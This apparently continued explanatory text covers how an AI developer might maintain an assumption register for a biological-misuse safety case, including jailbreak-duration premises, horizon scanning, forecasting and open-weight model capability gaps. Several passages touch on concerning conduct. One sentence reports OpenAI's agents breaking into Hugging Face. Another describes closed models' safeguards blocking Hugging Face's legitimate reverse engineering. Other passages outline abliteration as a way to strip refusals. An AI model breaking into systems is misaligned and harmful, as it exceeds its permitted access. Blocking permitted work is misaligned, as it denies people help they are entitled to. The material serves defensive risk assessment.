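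The three-month figure comes from example parameters, and the writers call their choice of one month arbitrary. The simulation also relies on three assumptions:

- Once the safeguards fail, the assistant behaves like one that never had any.
- The speed at which an attacker's chance of success grows depends only on that chance so far and on the assistant in use. An attacker who is halfway through can therefore carry on at the faster pace.
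- The jailbreak does not change how many attempts take place or when.

The last of these is the most doubtful, since a widely reported jailbreak could encourage people to try, and risk would then reach the limit sooner. But the published pseudocode, an outline of the simulation's program, appears to count an attacker's progress before the jailbreak twice. If the program that produced the three-month figure did the same, it overstated the risk, and the real delay would be somewhat longer.

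P2 matters more than the table suggests. If a novice needs months of guidance, the developer can take a month to react. If a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, a one-month response is too slow, as the writers acknowledge, and they leave such fast threats as an open question. When P2 fails, the formula no longer describes the threat, because it counts only attempts that take two weeks or more. A table of switching values cannot show that kind of failure, so premises that the formula needs in order to apply should go near the top of the ranking even when they have no number.

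To illustrate the scale for P4, suppose the average chance of success would be 1.5% without the safeguards. Uplift would then settle at 5.0, far over the limit. The average reaches 0.9% when a quarter of attempts face no effective safeguard. A four-day jailbreak once a year would leave most attempts unaffected, but one that stayed open for months would not.

### The objection that the numbers are guesses

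Nobody knows how many people will try to make a biological weapon next year (a), or how much damage an average success would do (D). Errors in these figures multiply. If a could be anything from 2 to 12 and D anything from 30 to 300, uplift in the example could be anything from 0.12 to 7.2. That range extends well above the limit of 2, so the calculation cannot establish that the assistant is safe.

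Cybercrime has far more data, but estimates of its harm are still very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues say they chose their attack volumes and success probabilities for illustration. They conclude that the evidence on biological risk is too thin to support a numerical threshold, and use their method there only to identify missing evidence.

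The example safety case accepts much of this objection. It calls its formula a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argues that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. It advises caution when a conclusion is highly sensitive to the details. It also suggests conservative estimates, but warns that a developer that is too conservative will keep "crying wolf" and burden itself for no reason.

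In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) offer another defence of publishing numbers, which is that they let experts find exactly where they disagree. A label such as "moderate risk" does not. In their own study, nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists invited estimated how AI would change one kind of ransomware attack. The specialists disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success, though this may partly be because a probability cannot exceed 1. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

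A developer can be fairly confident about which quantity needs the smallest percentage rise to reach the limit while having little idea of the total risk. In the uplift formula, the chance of success with the assistant always needs a smaller percentage rise than a or D does, provided that uplift starts above zero and below the limit and that attackers have some chance without the assistant. Uplift depends on the gap between these two chances, and raising the larger one widens the gap by a larger percentage. Errors in the other inputs can therefore change the estimate of total risk without changing the ranking. If D were 50 instead of 100, attempts would have to quadruple to reach the limit, while the chance of success with the assistant would still need a smaller rise, of 86%.

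A developer still needs to compare these percentages with how far each quantity might plausibly move. Attempts could double after a single piece of propaganda, whereas a 29% rise in success might require a lasting failure of the filter. The developer can run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each quantity at random from its plausible range thousands of times, and see which ones most often push uplift over the limit. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), which ranks hazards for electric vertical-takeoff aircraft, recommends this method for finding which expert judgements most affect a ranking and which parts of the ranking stay stable.

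The developer also cannot rely on a ranking that someone else made for a different threat. Murray and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks, using AI-simulated experts for many of the estimates, and looked at four factors: the number of attackers, how often each attacks, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. No factor was consistently the main cause of the increase in risk from AI, and a factor that was crucial in one model could be insignificant in another. The method also affected some results. In an espionage scenario, AI seemed to reduce risk, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline.

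### Ranking without numbers

When a developer cannot defend any figure for a premise, it can still compare premises on importance, fragility and speed of change.

A premise's importance is how much the argument would suffer if the premise were false. A premise matters more if the conclusion can't be reached without it. Barrett and colleagues note that combining alternative arguments can reduce the set of assumptions a safety case needs. For instance, if the developer could show that DNA screening alone would stop most novices, its conclusion would depend less on the filter, so P4 would matter less.

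Fragility is how little it would take to make the premise false. A premise is fragile if the latest evidence is close to the limit, or if the evidence is so weak that the premise may already have failed. Speed of change is how soon a sound premise could become false, compared with how often anyone checks it.

Car safety engineers make similar judgements when they assess a hazard by its severity, people's exposure to it and how controllable it is. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applied the same scheme to an argument by Google DeepMind that its models could not secretly pursue goals of their own. The company had not said how critical the hazard was, so the reviewers made their own assessment. They recommend that reviewers always do this and compare the result with the developer's. This practice would also suit an assumption register.

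For the example register, and a claim about uplift, the judgements might be as follows.

| Premise | Importance | Fragility | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| P4: Jailbreaks short-lived | High: the filter is the main barrier | Medium: slowest repair four days, limit seven | Days |
| P2: Need for sustained help | High: the filter and the response time both depend on it | Medium: the evidence is interviews, not trials | Months |
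| P1: Number of attempts | High: risk rises in proportion | Unknown: hidden attackers leave no record | Weeks to years |
| P5: Defenders keep their present level of protection | Medium: a second barrier | Low: 90% against a limit of 80% | Months to years |
| P3: No equally useful unsafeguarded model | Low for uplift, high for absolute risk | Medium: 25 points behind, limit 10 | One day, when a model is released |

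It is safer to sort the premises by importance first, and then use fragility and speed to separate those of similar importance, than to turn these words into scores from 1 to 3 and multiply them. The scores would only put the judgements in order, since a "high" isn't necessarily three times as serious as a "low". Multiplying them could also give a very important premise a low score because it changes slowly. Sorting by importance puts P4 first, P2 second and P1 third, although P1's unknown fragility is a reason to spend money on better evidence. For a claim about absolute risk, P3 would move up to join P4, because a single release could make it false immediately.

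Several people should judge the assumptions separately before discussing them. In a Delphi study, experts give their views independently, see or discuss the others' reasons, and then answer again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method to rank AI risks with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. Five or six people would be enough to try it on a register. If they all put P4 first but disagree about the order of P1 and P2, the developer should treat those two as equal and find out why the raters disagree. One person may be thinking of a lone novice and another of an organised group. The premise would then need rewording before anyone could rank it.

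## Scanning for changes nobody has listed

A register covers only the changes its writers thought of, however well it ranks them. Each indicator tracks one premise, so it can stay steady while attackers find a method that the premise doesn't cover. In the example register, P2's indicator is a set of practice tasks, which would still show novices struggling with laboratory work even if real attackers could pay someone else to do it.

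Terrorists have often benefited from changes that had little to do with weapons. According to an article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, the growth of air travel in the 1960s gave them a new kind of target, and television brought their attacks into people's homes. Someone tracking only indicators about explosives would have missed both changes.

Watching known threats can also distract from others. Before September 2001, American officials were so focused on hostile states such as Iraq that they discounted al-Qa'ida, according to another article in CTC Sentinel.

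AI companies may have a similar blind spot. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* describes interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. They said the group had used mainstream AI models since 2023, for conventional fighting as well as propaganda. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to take conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The hypothetical developer would not learn of this kind of misuse from premises P1 to P5, because its safety case covers only biological weapons.

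### How a scan works

*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a guide from the UK Government Office for Science, divides a horizon scan into five steps: recruit the scanners, identify sources, gather material, analyse it and write up the results. A developer can adapt this method, but also needs to connect the results to its assumption register.

Scanning starts with a scoping question. If the question is too narrow, the team can miss important changes. For example, a team that studies the future of the car may miss a shift to other ways of travelling. The hypothetical developer might ask, "What could change before the end of 2027 that would make a biological attack easier, or make our evidence out of date?" GO-Science recommends looking ahead 10 or 20 years, which is too long for a safety case that will expire much sooner.

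Two or three people can organise the scan, starting with up to ten scanners from different backgrounds. The scanners should look beyond the organisation's usual reading, to sources such as trade journals, foreign-language news, specialists' blogs and other organisations' scans. An AI developer would add other companies' reports on misuse.

Each scanner writes roughly one page a week on a single development, explaining what it is, how it relates to the question and why it might matter. At that rate, ten scanners produce about 60 pages in six weeks. Each page also records the date, the source and a category: political, economic, social, technological, legal or environmental. Counting the pages in each category shows whether the team is reading too much about technology and too little about the other categories.

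The organisers filter items only after collection, because GO-Science wants scanners to include those that seem irrelevant at first. They can remove duplicates and check claims against the original source. GO-Science then asks the team to place each development on a grid of likelihood and impact. For a safety case, it is risky to discard items at this stage just because they look unlikely. Lidovky.cz's *Čtvrtstoletí od 11. září znásobuje teroristickou hrozbu umělá inteligence* cites the economist Thomas Schelling's warning, in the 1962 foreword to a book on Pearl Harbor, that planners tend to mistake the unfamiliar for the improbable.

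The team next groups the remaining pages. GO-Science finds it more interesting to group by themes that emerge from the material than by the original categories. For each group, the developer asks which step of the safety case would fail if the trend continued, and which quantity in the uplift formula would change. If the trend could cause serious harm without affecting any step, the safety case may be too narrow.

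The developer should record an outcome for each group. It can rewrite a register entry, add one, set a question to answer by a certain date, or drop the matter and give a reason.

### One signal from scan to register

In this invented example, a scanner reads in January 2027 that a start-up lets customers order complete laboratory experiments online by describing them in ordinary language. On its own, this looks like business news. In the same six weeks, another scanner reports that a university has replaced some of its teaching laboratories with a similar service, and a third finds that prices have halved. The team groups the three pages under "paying others to do laboratory work".

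The group is relevant to P2 because the biologists the developer interviewed had assumed that novices would do their own bench work. If novices could buy that work, they might get further in the same time, which would raise p_pre(t), the chance of success with an unsafeguarded assistant.

The head of biosecurity research contacts the companies and learns that they accept orders only from institutions they have vetted. P2 still holds, but it depends on a condition that nobody had written down, so the developer rewrites the entry.

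| Field | Before the scan | After the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | A novice needs at least three weeks of repeated guidance | A novice needs at least three weeks of repeated guidance, even with access to paid laboratory services |
| Evidence | Interviews with biologists | The same interviews, marked as not covering paid services |
| Indicator | Practice tasks after one day of unfiltered help | The same tasks, plus a version in which novices can order laboratory work |
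| Fragility | Medium | High until the new tests are complete |

The new statement is harder to support, so the developer is now less confident in P2, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. The developer can also watch the companies' vetting rules for early signs of change.

### Expert panels

Signals are often too vague to check, and a panel of experts can help sharpen them. GO-Science suggests 12 to 16 people for a Delphi study, in which panellists answer anonymously. Each contributes about ten ideas, then picks the ten most important from the combined list. In the last round, the panel rates roughly the top 40% for importance and, if useful, urgency. With 14 experts, the first round would produce about 140 ideas. If the organisers merged similar ones and 60 remained, the panel would rate about 24.

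This ideally takes three to six months, which is far too slow for a premise such as P4, where a jailbreak can matter within days. It suits slower changes, such as the spread of laboratory services. GO-Science also warns that a panel with a narrow range of views risks groupthink, and that low-scoring issues may still point to future controversies.

A workshop is faster than collecting anonymous answers. Leiden University's *Innovating terrorism with AI* (2024) describes a two-day meeting in The Hague where 26 specialists from eleven countries discussed how terrorists might exploit AI. But workshop participants hear one another's views, so their answers are less independent.

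Panels are better at setting priorities than at producing indicators. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes dangerous capabilities as a low-probability, high-impact risk, but that category is broad. It includes hacking, bioengineering and manipulation, so a developer would need to turn it into something it can observe.

### Forecasting questions

A forecasting question is a question about whether a specified event will happen by a set date, with the method for deciding the answer set in advance. For the invented signal, the question might be "Before 30 June 2027, will at least two companies accept orders for complete laboratory experiments from private individuals?" The developer would use the companies' published terms to settle it.

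Forecasters give a probability, and the developer can score it once the answer is known. A common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so the developer needs many questions to compare forecasters.

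Scores are almost useless for comparing forecasts of rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives a large biological attack a 1% chance next year and another gives it 0.1%. If no attack happens, both get nearly perfect scores, although their estimates differ by a factor of ten. It is better to ask about earlier and more common events, such as a change in who can buy laboratory services.

The wording of a prediction also affects how useful it is for scanning. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that an AI-related security incident would be severe enough for NATO or the United Nations to convene urgently. The UN Security Council had already held a high-level debate on AI in September 2025, so a routine meeting would not be enough to fulfil the prediction. The urgency condition makes the prediction easier to judge, but the prediction is a poor early warning because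 it can come true only after a serious incident.

### Pre-mortems

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a failure has already happened and work backwards to explain it. The hypothetical developer might tell its staff: "It is December 2027. Someone has carried out a biological attack with our model's help, and every indicator looked normal. What did we miss?" Staff could write their answers separately before comparing them.

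In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* by Casper, Kamachee and colleagues. The paper uses current evidence to study how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It examines choices across a model's lifecycle, outlines two hypothetical scenarios and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack might occur.

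In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper explained that a major event is a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The researchers took these figures from definitions of critical incidents or risks in some frontier AI laws. Fixed thresholds make it easier to agree on whether a major attack has happened, but a developer should also record smaller incidents, because an AI-assisted attack that killed ten people could still disprove a premise.

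All nine predictions concern how the first major attack will happen, so none can serve directly as an early indicator. A developer would have to derive an indicator from whatever must happen before the attack. In the interview, Casper gave two expectations that show how this might work. One is that the attack will probably be biological, chemical or cyber, all of which companies and government institutes already test for. This helps a developer decide where to look, but doesn't give it anything to measure.

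He also thinks a major attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. This expectation is more useful because a developer can watch the capabilities of open-weight models long before any attack. Casper estimates that they trail closed models by about six months, and that one might match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. The second estimate would make a good forecasting question if it had an agreed test and an exact date.

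The supply of models with their safeguards removed is another possible indicator, but the count depends on the method. Casper said a keyword search on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing open models, finds 15,000 uncensored models. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports more than 29,000 repositories that advertise models as uncensored or without safeguards. One model can appear in several repositories, so a developer that switched from one count to the other could mistake a change of method for a doubling of supply. Neither figure shows how many attackers use these models. Tech Against Terrorism, the British non-profit whose research CBS News reported, found no evidence of terrorist or extremist use apart from one extremist chatbot.

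Focusing on one dramatic attack may also hide gradual change. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The Boko Haram interviews fit that view, since they describe many small improvements and no mass-casualty attack. A developer could run a second pre-mortem in which harm builds up over several years without a major event.

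*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes systematically generating and refining catastrophic scenarios to counter the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones. Imagining a scenario can add to the list of possibilities, but it is not evidence that the scenario is likely.

### Gaps in outside information

Scanners can only work with the information available to them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the main stages of AI risk management and found large gaps. Public incident databases rely heavily on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or most severe ones. They also cannot include kinds of events that have never happened.

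Developers have also published little about where their models run and what people do with them, and the available data on harm is hard to combine. Independent assessors could help, but there is little agreement on what they should examine, how much access they need or what they should publish. In some audits described as external, the developer chooses and pays the assessor and can sometimes block negative findings.

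Ziosi and colleagues define external information as what developers learn from third-party testing and outside use of their systems. Even if developers closed all these gaps, they would still know little about attackers who use other products. The paper criticises capability-based risk thresholds for often neglecting the threat landscape, but deliberately proposes no solutions.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) makes change over time a formal part of AI assessments. It was written at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, for developers and auditors. Fairness, transparency and reliability each have a risk area called "control of dynamics", with its own risk analysis, objectives, criteria and measures. The measures are grouped under four headings: data, the AI component, embedding, and operation. A developer could use the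 same sequence for external premises, but would need to add headings for attackers, competing models and defenders.

### Whether scanning works

There is little evidence on how often horizon scanning finds changes that matter. GO-Science concedes that it is hard to prove afterwards that this kind of work produced a benefit, partly because the benefit may be a bad idea that someone avoided. *Identifying the science and technology dimensions of emerging public policy issues* describes an exercise in which a broad group used a modified Delphi method to cut a long list to thirty priorities. The exercise shows that a panel can agree on a manageable list, but not that it chose the right issues. To test that, someone would have to compare the list with later events and count the false alarms and the changes it missed.

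Scanning can easily produce more material than anyone can use. If ten scanners each write a page a week, they produce 520 pages a year. Reading those at 15 minutes a page takes 130 hours, not counting time spent checking sources or attending workshops. A small developer could use fewer scanners, or follow GO-Science's shorter version, which omits the workshop. Dropping sources that rarely produce anything also saves time, but an unusual source may be the only one that contains an unexpected signal.

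Hindsight makes scans hard to judge. After an attack, a page that mentioned the method would look like an obvious warning, even if it had been one of hundreds of equally plausible pages. The developer should therefore keep the discarded pages, with the date and reason for each decision. Ziosi and colleagues similarly want risk registers to record the methods used to find risks and every change.

A scan can also find signals that lead to no decision. The UK government's *Review of Cross-Government Horizon Scanning* (2012) lists about twenty departments and agencies that scanned regularly. Yet it found that earlier attempts to build the practice into government had brought no lasting success, and that departments had no agreed definition of horizon scanning. GO-Science advises teams to plan, before they start, how they will use the findings, and to involve decision-makers throughout instead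 of handing them a final report. In the invented example, the developer could require the head of biosecurity research, by P2's review on 31 March 2027, to rewrite the entry or record why it should stay the same.

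## Tracking what open-weight models can do

P3 in the example register fails if an open-weight model scores within 10 points of the developer's own model on a laboratory planning test. The best open-weight model is now 25 points behind. Such gaps are hard to measure because the result depends heavily on the test. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and evaluators have put it between 3.4 and almost seven months behind closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private.

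### Measuring the gap

The tasks should come from the threat in the safety case. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, does this for hacking with short technical tasks, multi-stage attack scenarios and open-ended searches for weaknesses in real targets. The hypothetical developer could build a similar range of tasks for laboratory work, from single questions about a harmless procedure to complete plans and the diagnosis of failed experiments.

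The tasks should also stay private, because a model may have seen published ones in training. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, two closed Anthropic models. On an unpublished programming test run by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how memorised code can distort measurements of the next model in the series.

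Testers should remove the model's safeguards, because attackers can. One method, abliteration, alters the parameters so that the model stops refusing requests. A security specialist quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* says that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers could weaken GLM-5.3's refusals and still have it perform most of its normal tasks. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals in place, so the scores may understate what an attacker could get from an altered copy. Since removing refusals can also damage a model, the developer should test both the original and the altered version and record the higher score.

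Attackers can also give a model better prompts and tools. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies. An error of that size could change the conclusion about whether P3 holds. The developer should put as much effort into testing its own unfiltered model as into testing open-weight models, or the gap between them will look smaller than it is.

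To turn scores into a time lag, the developer needs a rule for dating the match. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses this one:

gap = D − T

The gap for an open-weight model is the time between the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as high and the open-weight model's release. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model from March 2026, on a general index of AI ability, so its gap is 3.4 months.

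A small change in an open-weight model's score can greatly change its estimated lag behind closed models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a general Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6 on this index, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. The central score falls between those of two closed models from November 2025, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the lag is about five months. At the bottom of the range, Kimi K2.6 would match only GPT-5, from August 2025, and at the top it would match GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after it. The closed models' scores are about as uncertain, and the errors are probably correlated, so the real range of possible lags is likely to be narrower.

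The lag also grows between releases. If an open-weight model matches a four-month-old closed model on the day it appears, and the next open-weight model appears three months later, the lag reaches seven months just before that second release. The average lag over the whole period is therefore longer than the lag on release days. For P3 the release-day figure matters more, because attackers can download the new model immediately.

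### What evaluators have found

In an October 2025 analysis, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the state of the art by an average of three months on its general index. Edwards and Emberson (2026) repeated the comparison for the period since January 2026 in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* and found a gap of four months.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers only hacking. It compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months before it. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven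 months older.

UK AISI puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of models from 2025. V4-Pro was further behind than this on the network attack, where it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that came out seven months earlier and was already behind the frontier at the time. UK AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not try to maximise their performance.

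A lower price can partly make up for lower ability. One run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with the stronger model.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, evaluated GLM-5.2 in August 2026. The Next Web's headline, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, overstates open-weight models' hacking ability. Both government institutes found GLM-5.2 well behind the strongest closed models at hacking.

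By then Z.ai had a stronger model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that the company would delay releasing the model's weights by two weeks because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests and cites CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 succeeded in three of 13 attack scenarios.

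GLM-5.3's lag behind closed models again depends on the test. In Anthropic's trials on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four months before GLM-5.3, succeeded in 56. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index, which combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open-weight models are dangerous, so the broader index is the better guide to hacking in general, though ExploitBench is more relevant to an attacker who needs only a browser exploit.

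| Evaluator | What the test covers | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | Average of the best | Various | 3 |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability | Average of the best | Various | 4 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
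| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | About 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | Various | 6–7 |

The hypothetical developer can't take its figure for P3 from this table, because none of the tests covers laboratory planning. UK AISI warns that its results do not support inferences about other capabilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and the model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did. But CAISI graded the answers for compliance and detail and did not check whether they were correct.

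### How long P3 can last

The published lags can still show how soon a premise like P3 might fail. Suppose the developer's model is new, open-weight models will match it in L months, and they close the 25-point gap at a steady rate. P3 fails once they have made up 15 of the 25 points:

life of P3 = L × (25 − 10) / 25 = 0.6 × L

| Time until open-weight models match the developer's model | Life of P3 | Date of failure if the developer tested on 1 October 2026 |
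|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.4 months | Mid-December 2026 |
| 7 months | 4.2 months | Early February 2027 |
| 10 months | 6 months | End of March 2027 |

The register schedules the first review of P3 for 31 March 2027. With a four-month gap, the developer would rely on a false premise for three and a half months before then. Open-weight models would fully match the developer's model on 1 February, still two months before the review. P3 would stay true until the review only if the gap were ten months, the longest that UK AISI measured in 2025. If the model had already been on sale for two months when the developer wrote the entry, P3 would stay true for only 1.2 months with a four-month gap.

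Progress is uneven in practice, and a single release could make P3 false. The developer should therefore check P3 whenever someone releases a strong open-weight model, as well as on the scheduled date. It may get some warning if the model is offered as a service before its weights are released. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. A developer could also run its own tests before the weights are released, then repeat them without safeguards once it could download the weights.

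Waiting for other people's results would take longer. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights were due, and Epoch AI's index result followed on 16 October. Published statements about what open-weight models cannot do also go out of date quickly. Shortly before GLM-5.3's weights came out, Epoch AI wrote that open-weight models did not yet have the hacking abilities that OpenAI and Anthropic were restricting. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

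### Why a general index can mislead

Models with similar scores on a general index can still differ greatly in one dangerous skill. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both scored about 91% on graduate-level science questions. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Opus 4.8 scored 38%. A test on which every strong model scores above 90% does little to distinguish between them, but it still counts towards an overall score.

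The developer can't solve this by adding a fixed correction, since the error can go in either direction. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the closed frontier in hacking than in general ability, but Kimi K3 was further behind in hacking. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 beat some leading closed models in certain categories, but UK AISI and CAISI found it far behind on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average.

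The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, could be the reason. A US official has accused Moonshot of this. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking questions, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have seen few good examples of hacking. If this is right, the same could apply to dangerous biology, which closed developers also filter, and a distilled model's general score would overstate the threat to P3. But the accusation is unproven, and a company could train its next model directly on the missing skill.

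Averages can also hide occasional successes. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, but it finished the whole attack in one run out of ten. If each run has a 10% chance of success and the runs are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder. For P3, the developer should record both an open-weight model's average score and the best plan it produces, although a novice may not be able to tell which of ten plans is the good one.

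### Whether to relax safeguards when open-weight models catch up

If P3 fails, the developer's marginal risk falls, because attackers can get similar help elsewhere. Some people see this as a reason to relax a closed model's safeguards, which also obstruct legitimate users. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models. According to CBS News, the models' safeguards misclassified the company's reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead.

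Opponents reply that absolute risk has gone up, and that small increases add up across companies. Suppose each company may release a model that adds no more than half a percentage point to an attacker's chance of success, measured against what is already available. After six releases that each add the full half point, the chance has risen from 1% to 4%, even though every company has kept to its limit.

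Two models can also have equal test scores without being equally useful to an attacker. A novice may struggle to run a large open-weight model but can easily use a chat website. The operator of a closed model can see misuse, ban the account, and restore a filter it has relaxed, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. After P3 fails, the hypothetical developer could therefore allow more ordinary biology questions while still monitoring for people trying to make a weapon.

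The companies' own rules differ on this point. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions make it harder for companies to quietly relax their safeguards one after another, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

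The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific. It says that some safeguards are much less valuable to society unless all relevant organisations apply them, and that the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It sets no test for when a competitor's behaviour justifies a change. Either company may have revised these clauses since 2025, so a developer should check the current text before citing them as precedent.

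Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, makes some commitments depend on competitors. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads it as a plan to match competitors that have strong safeguards, and to hold back a potentially unsafe model only if Anthropic is in the lead. Otherwise Anthropic would keep pace, on the grounds that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe. thezvi objects that the policy contains almost no binding commitments about releases. But Anthropic expects to meet the standard it recommends for the whole industry on known biological and chemical weapons, so a strong open-weight model would not automatically lead it to relax its filters for such weapons. thezvi doubts that any open-weight model could meet that standard.

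### The case for open-weight models

Open-weight models also help defenders, though the failure of P3 would not show this. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that open models let more people find and fix weaknesses. They also acknowledged that open models carry real and distinct risks. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. Fasano and colleagues nevertheless accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people secure their systems.

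Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web, Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can update its defenses. Delangue's argument is weaker still for the hypothetical developer's threat, because protecting a population from a pathogen takes much longer than sending customers a fix for a new software flaw, even with a vaccine already designed.

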